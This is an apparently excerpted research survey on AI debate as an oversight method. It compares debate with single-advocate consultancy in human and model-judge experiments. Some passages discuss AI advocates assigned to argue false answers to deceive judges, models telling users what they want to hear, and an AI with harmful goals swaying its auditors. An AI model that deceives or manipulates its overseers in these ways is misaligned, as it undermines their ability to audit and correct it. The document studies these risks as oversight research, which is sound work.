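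### When an opponent should help

Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed how interested parties try to influence a decision-maker with verifiable information. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may need to hear from only one party. For instance, if a car seller says nothing about the brakes, an experienced buyer assumes they are bad. An inexperienced buyer doesn't draw that conclusion, and adding a second party is not generally enough to protect him.

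Milgrom and Roberts found an exception when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition between them can then reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests, so this is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a rebuttal gain even with judges as trusting as the persuadees.

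Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, give a simple version of the reasoning. A decision-maker has to choose between two actions, and two informed sources with opposite biases can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Whatever the facts are, one of the sources wants her to choose correctly. If she were about to choose wrongly, that source could reveal the facts and change her mind. She therefore doesn't choose wrongly in any equilibrium, meaning any outcome in which no party could do better by changing only their own behaviour. With a single source, she can still make mistakes when the source benefits from them.

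The result changes completely if the sources can say anything without penalty and the decision-maker can't verify it, which economists call cheap talk. There is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores both sources and acts on her prior. Sanesi and Vaccari also describe a more informative equilibrium, in which each source recommends the action it prefers. Because the sources have opposite biases, they agree only when the facts are clear-cut, and the decision-maker can then safely follow them. But debaters with fixed opposite sides never agree, so this equilibrium also leaves the judge with only her prior, as the fourth premise predicts.

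Most real arguments lie somewhere between proof and cheap talk. In Sanesi and Vaccari's main model, a source can misreport the facts but faces a larger penalty the further it strays from them, perhaps legal or reputational. Under the equilibria they consider most plausible, adding an opposed source helps the decision-maker if the penalties for that source's lies are large enough. As those penalties rise, the second source causes fewer mistakes but still restrains the first. In some other equilibria, though, a sufficiently suspicious decision-maker learns almost everything from a single source and does better than she would with two.

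*Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies a similar contest between two sources, in which information that is easier to verify is harder to misreport, so a source loses more by lying about it. In a debate, the opponent would have to impose much of that loss. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because lying isn't worthwhile if the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can then test it and penalise the liar.

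In the conspiracy experiments, the judge could not test the disputed claim. Those experiments are close to cheap talk, where theory gives little reason to expect a gain from rebuttal. The debates that Michael and colleagues ran are closer to Milgrom and Roberts's model, because the interface marked quotations from the hidden story as genuine. The fourth premise may be roughly right when the judge cannot test the claims and wrong when the judge can.

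The proof must also be short enough for the judge to hear in full. Sanesi and Vaccari's simple version assumes that a source can reveal everything relevant at once. Kovařík and Carey consider a judge who will listen to only N facts from each debater. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them and the judge will reach the right answer, but if it depends on N + 1, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

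Some questions are harder for the honest debater than others. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions hold. The honest debater has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a true fact that looks fatal to the honest case until somebody explains it. Explaining it uses up one of the honest debater's turns, and the dishonest debater can then raise another such fact. The judge may run out of patience while still holding the wrong impression, even though nobody has lied. In the toy model, this could appear as a negative rebuttal gain.

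As a simple check, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the debaters' speaking order. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth very well.

### Hopeful and fearful readings

Costello and colleagues suggest that even if models can promote conspiracy theories effectively, debunking may still have the advantage where bots on both sides compete. They base this on the mock posts, where people who heard a theory debunked changed what they would share much more than people who heard it promoted. That could matter on social media, where people read what others post. It is weaker evidence about a judge, who has to report what she believes rather than what she would be comfortable posting.

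The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford offers a different kind of reassurance in *Language models are persuasive* (2025). He points out that anyone whom a model persuades in one direction is likely to meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election campaign. He adds that whatever originally led a person to a belief will probably reassert itself after the conversation. This is a good reason not to expect chatbots to change public opinion at will. But if opposing influences cancel out and people return to their earlier beliefs, those who started out wrong would still be wrong.

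Stafford is optimistic about the truth for different reasons. He thinks persuaders ultimately have to work with a common stock of facts, which discussion, the media and fact-checkers help maintain, and that people will stop trusting models that push lies. He also describes a pessimistic alternative, an arms race in which each side hunts for useful facts and invents them when it can't find any. The correctives he has in mind work over months or years, but a debate judge usually decides in one sitting. She can't draw on them unless the debate gives her some way to check facts. A general loss of trust in models wouldn't help her much either, because she would discount the honest debater along with the dishonest one.

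Hackenburg and colleagues begin their paper on a contest between AI and human persuaders by describing the opposite fear, that whoever has the most powerful AI will win. A campaign with a better model could then beat a rival with a stronger case. In the toy model, the false pull would exceed the true pull because of who was arguing, regardless of the merits of the case.

Debate partly addresses this, because its designers can put the same model on both sides. That removes the difference in skill, but the false answer may still be easier to argue for than the true one.

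Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the fear that an AI system with harmful goals could sway the people auditing it. An auditor who hears only from that system is like a judge with a single consultant. An equally capable opposing system would give her a second case to weigh against the first. But if she can't check anything the two systems disagree about, she may end up with the opinion she had before the audit.

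## Human judges with one advocate and with two

Researchers can find out what an opponent contributes by giving judges the same kind of question with either one advocate or two. Several groups have done this with human judges, and the table gives results from three of their experiments. All three used assigned consultancy for the single advocate, so that advocate argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The figures show how often the judges' final answers were right, with their accuracy beforehand in brackets where the researchers measured it.

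| Questions | Advocates | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories the judge can't read | People | 74% | 84% |
| Stories the judge can't read | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Claims about COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 60% (61%) | 70% (63%) |
| Science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% (51%) | 58% (41%) |

The story questions come from Michael et al. (2023), the COVID-19 claims from Rahman et al. (2025), and the science questions from Carro et al. (2026). Debate leads by 9 or 10 points in three of the four rows, but each of those leads needs some explanation.

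### How firm the leads are

Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies, all with human advocates, and found a statistically significant gap in judge accuracy (p = 0.04). Their test treated sessions as independent, but the same 19 people did all the arguing and judging, and stories were reused across sessions. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the set of debaters changed over time. If judges improved with practice, the late start would have helped consultancy. The changes in debaters could have helped either format.

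Judges also ended debates sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Because the scoring rule penalized extra rounds, judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% at the start and stopping. Judges of debates averaged −0.89.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies on fairly specific questions, such as whether home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Debate's ten-point advantage combines a 6.9-point gain during the debates, a 1.4-point loss during the consultancies, and a 1.8-point lead that the debate sessions had before anyone argued.

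Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's summary gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics because it compares debate with consultancy, which lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.

Most of that difference came from sessions in which the consultant was wrong. In those sessions, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 64% to 29%, while sceptics' accuracy fell only from 58% to 47%. When the consultant was right, mainstream judges ended at 86% and sceptics at 82%. So the sceptics resisted false arguments better and were almost as willing to accept true ones. This pattern may be due to chance, because a test of whether prior beliefs changed debate's advantage was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

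The version of the study published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report a lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably about 4.

### Testing the newest comparison

Carro and colleagues' experiment matters most for the argument from persuasion studies, because the judges had no trusted quotations. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true one was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and given up. One debater cited Concorde, and the other replied that nobody can ban something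 that doesn't functionally exist.

A judge who had heard of Concorde could decide the debate about it from memory, but on many of the other topics she had to rely on what the debaters told her. The researchers wrote the statements, and no expert in the relevant fields checked them.

Carro and colleagues' main finding was that debate improved accuracy significantly (adjusted p = 0.028) and consultancy did not (p = 1.0). These results don't establish that debate works better than consultancy, because two changes of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group. Their detailed results for human judges include no direct test of debate against consultancy.

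The detailed results give the group sizes (92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy) and the number of people who changed their answers in each direction, which is enough for a rough comparison. The p-values below are not corrected for multiple testing.

| What is compared | Debate minus consultancy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy beforehand | −10 points | 0.19 |
| Accuracy afterwards | +9 points | 0.24 |
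| Accuracy afterwards, adjusted for first answers | +12 points | 0.08 |
| Change in accuracy | +19 points | 0.03 |

The result depends on how one accounts for the groups' different starting accuracy. Comparing the changes in accuracy favours debate, because the debate group started at 41% on two-way questions, which is below chance, and would tend to rise even if people reconsidered their answers at random. Comparing only the final scores ignores this lower start. The adjusted figure is probably the fairest, since it estimates how the two groups would have ended up if the same share of each had been right at first. It leaves debate with a sizeable lead that could still be due to chance. Debate's final 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance (p ≈ 0.17).

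Two other groups of participants read the same kind of debate and gave an answer before discussing it. Including them makes 324 debate judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This starting accuracy is much closer to the consultancy group's 51%. The gain shrinks to 10 points, which is about 13 points better than the change in the consultancy group (p ≈ 0.10). The pooled gain is a better estimate of how much debate helps a reader than the headline gain of 16 points.

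The two conditions differed in more than the number of advocates. The debate group read a finished transcript, while the consultancy group chatted with the consultant and could ask questions. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. Across the whole project, Carro and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the people they recruited, some for failing an attention check that came after the arguments. If one format was more tiring, the people who remained in each group might not be comparable.

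So the experiment points the same way as the other two, with weaker statistical support than its abstract suggests.

### Which judges an opponent helps

A debate can help a judge correct a wrong answer or keep a right one. The published figures from the COVID-19 and science experiments let readers separate these two effects.

| Experiment | Wrong at first, right at the end | Right at first, wrong at the end |
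|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, one advocate | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19, two advocates | 45% | 15% |
| Science, one advocate | 41% | 44% |
| Science, two advocates | 35% | 11% |

Nearly all of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges who started out right and were less likely to be talked out of the right answer. Debate was no better at correcting judges who started out wrong. The last row covers only the original 92 debate judges. Across all 324, 16% of those who started out right ended up wrong, still far below the 44% in consultancy.

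In debates, people who started out wrong changed their answers about three times as often as people who started out right. Under the pessimistic argument, two contradictory advocates would cancel each other out, and people would keep their initial answers whether right or wrong. Part of the gap may reflect judges' prior knowledge, since people who answer correctly at first are more likely to know something about the subject and be harder to shift. But the same was true in the consultancy groups, and there the gap was much smaller on COVID-19 and slightly reversed on science.

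Carro and colleagues also asked each participant about the general topic, for example whether humans have ever built working supersonic aircraft. Among debate judges who got the general question wrong, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the false answer.

Relying on a single adviser can also make people overconfident. In the science experiment, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their accuracy. Debate raised it from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues measured their judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231. Consultancy judges scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

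### Predicting the debates from the single advocates

The COVID-19 experiment includes all four conditions needed to calculate the rebuttal gain with the toy model's formula. A consultant arguing for the right answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%. In log-odds, these shifts are about 1.17 toward the truth and 0.96 away from it.

If the two effects added, judges who began at 63% would have finished the debates at 68%. They finished at 70%, so the rebuttal gain is about 0.1. Most of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy would have appeared even if the judges had learned nothing from the advocates' answers to each other.

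This is the best evidence so far that results from single advocates can predict what happens in a debate, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error of at least 0.5 in either direction. Splitting the judges by prior belief gives a gain of about 0.5 for the mainstream group and a loss of about 0.3 for the sceptics. These data are compatible with either a moderate benefit or a slight harm from rebuttal.

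The same sum predicts poorly for the human debates about hidden stories. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so the judges were right 60% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy with one consultant was 74%, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Since judges started near 50%, even dishonest consultants moved them slightly toward the truth on average. Adding the two effects predicts that more than 90% of debate verdicts would be right, but 84% were.

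Part of the shortfall may reflect a ceiling on accuracy. Some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, and Michael and colleagues estimated that nobody could score much above 92.5%. The addition also counts the judge's own questioning twice, because a judge who can catch a liar by asking for quotations already gets some of the benefit an opponent would provide.

### Better advocates

Michael and colleagues hoped that more skilled advocates would make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. When people from a university debate team replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy.

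GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell it was arguing for the wrong answer when they caught it in a clumsy lie or got it to supply good arguments for the other side. When it argued for the right answer, judges never got such a clear signal, so some doubt remained. As a debater, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text from the story per round as people did, and more than a third of what it quoted was repetition. Judges also rated its engagement with its opponent at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people.

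These results are suggestive at best. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant, and a rough test of whether switching between human and AI advocates affected debate and consultancy differently gives p ≈ 0.15. The human and AI advocates also differed in more than skill, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest.

The researchers found some further support by reading the sessions in which judges chose wrongly, about 25 consultancies and about 25 debates. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This should become more common as consultants get better at hiding things. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked evidence that would have helped. That mistake should become rarer as debaters become more skilled, though dishonest debaters would improve too. In 25% of the failed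 debates, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

### When the judge is a model

Developers would like to use AI judges for much of this work because human judges are slow and expensive. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped AI judges less than it helped people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both formats. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, a drop just short of statistical significance, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debate, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%.

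Most of the larger models already had the facts, so they had little to learn. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some judges to adopt a true or false view of the general topic. With a true view, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91% to 93% in debate and from 92% to 75% in consultancy. With a false view, it went from 13% to 8% in debate and from 11% to 21% in consultancy. Consultancy moved the model toward the consultant's position, while debate moved it further toward its assigned view.

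Human judges with mistaken beliefs moved strongly the other way after debates, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 4% to 20%. The prompts may explain some of this. The model's instructions were to answer authentically from its assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that keeps a false view may be following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when the judge must give up a belief.

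In Rahman and colleagues' study, every kind of model judge they tried was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gap was 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The advocates could draw on reference sources, which fits the idea that new information matters.

Elasky and Nakasako report, on the forum LessWrong, mostly negative results from coding and reasoning tasks in which advocates were free to choose their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the answers, without any arguments, worked at least as well as either. They attribute these results to cases in which both advocates were wrong and the judge endorsed a plausible argument anyway. Human judges in the story, COVID-19 and science experiments never faced that situation, because one of the two answers was always correct.

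### Consultancy as a stand-in for persuasion

Like a participant in a one-sided persuasion study, a judge in consultancy hears only one side. But the judge has to choose between two answers and may question the advocate, and in Michael and colleagues' experiment she also knew that the advocate might be lying. Each of these differences could make her harder to fool.

Whether the judge knows the rules should matter a good deal. If she knows that a coin toss decides which side the consultant takes, only the quality of the case should move her, because the choice of side is not evidence about the answer. A person chatting with an apparently neutral AI has another reasonable ground for believing it, since the AI would probably not be arguing for something false.

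Michael and colleagues' judges were in the best position to use this. They came from the same pool as the debaters, so many knew from experience what arguing for a wrong answer involved. They could keep asking questions and could trust the highlighted quotations. They also knew that one of two answers was correct, so a weak case for one counted in favour of the other. As a result, they were 60% accurate against skilled liars, whereas a typical persuasion study would suggest less than 50%.

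In the COVID-19 experiment, the chance to ask questions did little to protect judges. They could reply twice to a wrong consultant, but their accuracy still fell by more than 20 points. This drop is much closer to what persuasion studies find, so the COVID-19 consultancies are the better stand-in for a persuasion study. They are also the ones whose results, simply added together, came close to predicting the result of debate.

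Verdicts are hard to compare with belief shifts, but Rahman and colleagues also measured how far judges' confidence shifted toward the truth. Debate moved both belief groups an average of about 15 points toward the truth. Consultancy moved sceptics 7 points toward the truth and mainstream judges 13 points away from it.

### Whether assigned consultancy is too easy to beat

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, as Kenton and colleagues do, that a judge who always defers to an assigned consultant is bound to score badly. A real assistant is wrong much less often, so deferring to it may be a sensible policy that debate would struggle to improve on. Recchia and colleagues add that Sudhir and colleagues (2025) criticised assigned consultancy as a benchmark and proposed measuring directly how well a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

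On the COVID-19 claims, judges were right 84% of the time with a right consultant, 37% with a wrong one, and 70% after a debate. Judges would therefore have done as well with a consultant who was right 70% of the time as they did after a debate, and better with a more accurate consultant. With Michael and colleagues' human advocates, a consultant would have to be right about 86% of the time to match debate.

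These figures are based on the assumption that judges would react the same way to a consultant they knew was usually right. They would probably trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested people in roughly that position and found no overall benefit from showing them arguments for both answers first.

Recchia and colleagues trace the term "open consultancy" to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which developers train the consultant by rewarding it whenever a judge finds its chosen answer convincing. Roger argued that debate should have to beat a consultant trained this way, which is a tougher comparison than an untrained one. The story, COVID-19 and science experiments did not include an open consultant of either kind.

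Michael and colleagues defend assigned consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. Models already sometimes tell users what they want to hear, and such failures may become more frequent and harder to notice as models learn to argue better. Assigning the wrong side lets researchers study the dangerous case without waiting for a model that deceives people on its own. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge a practical advantage of an even split between right and wrong advice, which gives an experiment equal statistical power to study each.

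The objection concerns the average over right and wrong consultants, which describes no real adviser, while the defence concerns the results with wrong consultants, which show what happens when an adviser misleads. On the COVID-19 claims, judges were right 37% of the time after hearing a misleading consultant, 84% after an honest one and 70% after a debate. With the human advocates and hidden stories, adding an opponent raised accuracy from 60% to 84% when the lone advocate argued for the wrong answer, and lowered it from about 88% to 84% when the advocate argued for the right one.

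## What the opponent's reply adds

An opponent can help a judge in three ways. Suppose one model claims that a program works. A second model may simply disagree, which shows the judge that there is also a case for the other answer. It may present independent evidence, such as a crash report. Or it may rebut the first model's argument by pointing out that the test that argument relies on never runs the faulty part of the program.

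Of the three things an opponent adds, only the direct answer requires the opponent to have heard the other side. If judges benefit mainly from the other two, debate designers could collect two separate statements and skip the exchange. The comparisons of one advocate with two can't show where the benefit comes from, because adding an opponent adds all three at once. To isolate the effect of the reply, a study would need a further condition in which both advocates speak but never answer each other.

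### Readers in a hurry

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired experienced writers to read science fiction stories. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in up to 500 characters, and each picked one to three short passages as support. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All the workers could look through the story, but some also saw the passages, and others saw both the passages and the arguments.

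Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further, but many workers may hardly have read them. The median worker took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them, and three seconds is not long enough to read two paragraphs. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments.

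Parrish and colleagues suspected another cause. The two writers had worked independently, so neither argument mentioned the other's weaknesses. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by paying professional writers to rebut the existing arguments instead of making a fresh case. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments.

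Judges chose the right answer 72.8% of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2% afterwards. When they saw only the quoted passages, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges scored better by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Under those rules, the share of right answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% when judges saw the counter-arguments, and from 63.3% to 66.7% when they saw only passages. The counter-arguments therefore added less than one percentage point.

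Poor writing probably wasn't to blame, since reviewers gave a sample of the arguments average scores above 7 out of 10. Michael and colleagues later gave a likelier explanation, which is that the judges could open the story. Someone with five minutes and the full text can look for the answer herself, so she has less need of an opponent to find the flaw. The writers also couldn't respond after someone attacked their argument.

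### Two cases that never meet

AI debaters make it easy to run the missing comparison, in which the judge hears both sides but the advocates never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* calls this double consultancy. On the harder reading questions, AI judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two separate consultants and 65.7% with a debate. On the easier ones, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Hearing the second side raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and letting the advocates debate added at most another 4. Even that further gain may not come from the replies, because judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

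Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting their debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. Their debaters normally spoke at the same time, so a one-round debate had two opening statements and no replies. Letting the second debater read the first one's argument before speaking made no significant difference either. Kenton and colleagues regard the result on rounds as a mildly bad sign for debate, but they think it might change if models were trained to use the later rounds to attack their opponents' arguments.

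In the earlier, mostly negative study by Elasky and Nakasako, replies made the judge more likely to accept wrong solutions. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming task and argued for it, either separately or in a debate. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, judged the solutions and could accept both, one or neither. It accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the solutions, 39% after separate arguments and 90% after debates. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after separate arguments and 11% of the time after debates.

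Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident rivals who answer each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right. Separate arguments changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave after seeing only the solutions, while debates changed 21%. About three quarters of the changes after debates were for the worse, which would be a negative rebuttal gain in the toy model.

Better speeches reduced the problem in some cases. On one set of logic puzzles, when the model drafted four speeches and used the highest-scoring one, accuracy after debates between a single proposer and a critic rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only one of the researchers' 16 comparisons in which debate did better. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which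 Recchia co-wrote, is also about the limits of unstructured exchanges like these.

### What the opponent knows

The clearest gains come from opponents who have information that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions with four AI judges of different strengths. When the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge, judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy or no help, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still by reading the article. Most of the debaters' value seems to have come from passing on part of what it contained.

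On text questions with no hidden article, debate again beat assigned consultancy. Against the no-advocate baseline, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate and the debaters were no stronger than Gemini Pro 1.5. Those rows suggest that debate helps slightly or not at all. On questions with images, only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, and debate again made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

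An opponent may still help judges catch the errors of an advocate who chose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues studied this by selecting the debates and consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In these "open" consultancies, judges mostly agreed with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

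The trade-off matters because the models were usually right. On the questions with hidden articles, the losses outweighed the gains, and judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did better in consultancy. A user who only wants the right answer most of the time might therefore prefer the lone consultant. A developer training a model on the verdicts has more reason to want the opponent, because each wrong answer the judge accepts rewards the model for a mistake.

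### One objection from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge solutions to programming problems and grid puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge can see the whole problem and solution, so the critic can help only by noticing something the judge missed.

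Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For right solutions, precision (P) is the share of the solutions the judge accepts that are in fact right, and recall (R) is the share of right solutions that it accepts. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The researchers calculate a second F1 score in the same way for wrong solutions and rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepts every solution gets a low macro-F1. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 score for wrong solutions is zero.

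In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and published the scores below. Each pair lists the stronger model first and the judge second. "Critic's opening only" means the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. "Solution only" means it saw no arguments.

| Task | Models | Full debate | Critic's opening only | Full consultancy | Solution only |
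|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
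| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Including the later speeches changed the score by only −0.05 to +0.02, and lowered it in half of the rows. Elasky and colleagues conclude that rebuttals add little when the aim is just to get a verdict, though they leave open whether rebuttals are useful for training.

Replying to the other side may still be useful. The critic writes its opening after reading the solution, so the opening is already a reply. The researchers removed only the proposer's defence and everything that followed. Their result is better evidence that one good objection is enough than that objections don't matter.

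The last column also changes how some of the gains look. With gpt-oss on maths, debate beat consultancy by about 6 points but did no better than showing the judge the bare solution. The consultant's speeches had made the judge less accurate, and the critic only cancelled that harm, as the pessimistic argument predicts. In four of the other rows, debate beat the bare solution by between 5 and 19 points, which cancellation can't explain.

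### Better critics and judges who check

In the first five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them wasn't enough, because this was true of every model. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic's own verdicts were about as reliable as those of a judge who saw only the solution.

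Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem for itself. In the successful pairings, the rate was at least 78% in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, where it tended to summarise the disagreement without looking into it.

There were only five pairings, and the weak critics and the passive judges appeared in the same two, so we can't tell which problem caused the failures. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis. The successful judges may also have been less independent than they seemed. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, and they did worse when the critic was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall on code was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of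 this drop occurs because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without real scrutiny. In the transcripts of its correct verdicts, the same judge almost always appeared to check the work, so going through the steps of a check may not protect a judge from following a bad critic.

### Is a critic an opponent?

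Julian Michael, first author of the hidden-story debate paper, raised two objections in the comments on the post. One was that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in roughly equal numbers, while consultancy makes judges accept more. If half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting half of them and about 0.40 by accepting 90%, although its accuracy is the same in both cases. Debate could therefore appear to help without making judges any better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

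Elasky and colleagues accepted that this was a gap in their analysis and recalculated. On code, random judges who accepted solutions as often as the real judges would have scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference explains only about 1 of the 14 points that separated the formats. They also used Youden's J, which is the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts, so random guessing scores zero however often the judge accepts. Debate was still significantly better in all five cases where they had claimed a benefit.

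The size of the benefit does depend on the measure. In plain accuracy, debate beat consultancy by about 11 points on logic for both pairs of models. The larger Qwen pair gained 7.6 points on code but only 2.5 on maths, where its macro-F1 rose by 15.5. Plain accuracy has the opposite fault, since it overstates the skill of a judge who trusts a proposer that is usually right, so the fairest estimate probably lies between the two.

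Michael also objected that the set-up isn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The critic can agree with the proposer and doesn't have to defend a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues concede this. They chose the format because it allows a fair comparison with open consultancy, and they hope to train models in both this format and the zero-sum one.

Michael's point limits what the results show about debate. When a critic is free to agree, its objection is itself evidence against the solution, and a judge can do well by rejecting whatever the critic rejects. In a debate with fixed sides, somebody objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that there is an objection and has to assess its content. The experiments with critics show that a knowledgeable second opinion can help a weak judge, but they don't show that the judge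 could pick the better of two determined opponents.

### What a useful reply needs

Together, these experiments suggest that a reply helps when the opponent can see the fault in the other side's case, has a reason to expose it, and can point to something the judge can check.

The first condition fails when the opponent knows no more than the judge, as in the pairings where debate gave no benefit. It may also fail when both advocates are copies of one model and share its blind spots. Zero-sum debate has an advantage over a friendly critic on the second condition. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critics' mistakes were mostly failures to catch wrong solutions. An opponent who wins only by finding fault would have less reason to let these pass, but will also attack right answers.

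Whether the opponent's reply is worth that drawback depends on how well the judge can check the debaters' claims. A debater can support an objection with a verified quotation from a story the judge can't see, or with an input that makes a program crash. Such evidence is harder to find for a false objection. It is less clear how much checking a weak judge should do for itself. When Kenton and colleagues told their judges to reason step by step before answering, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They suspect that the weaker judges replaced the debaters' good reasoning with worse reasoning of their own.

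### Correcting a conspiracy theory

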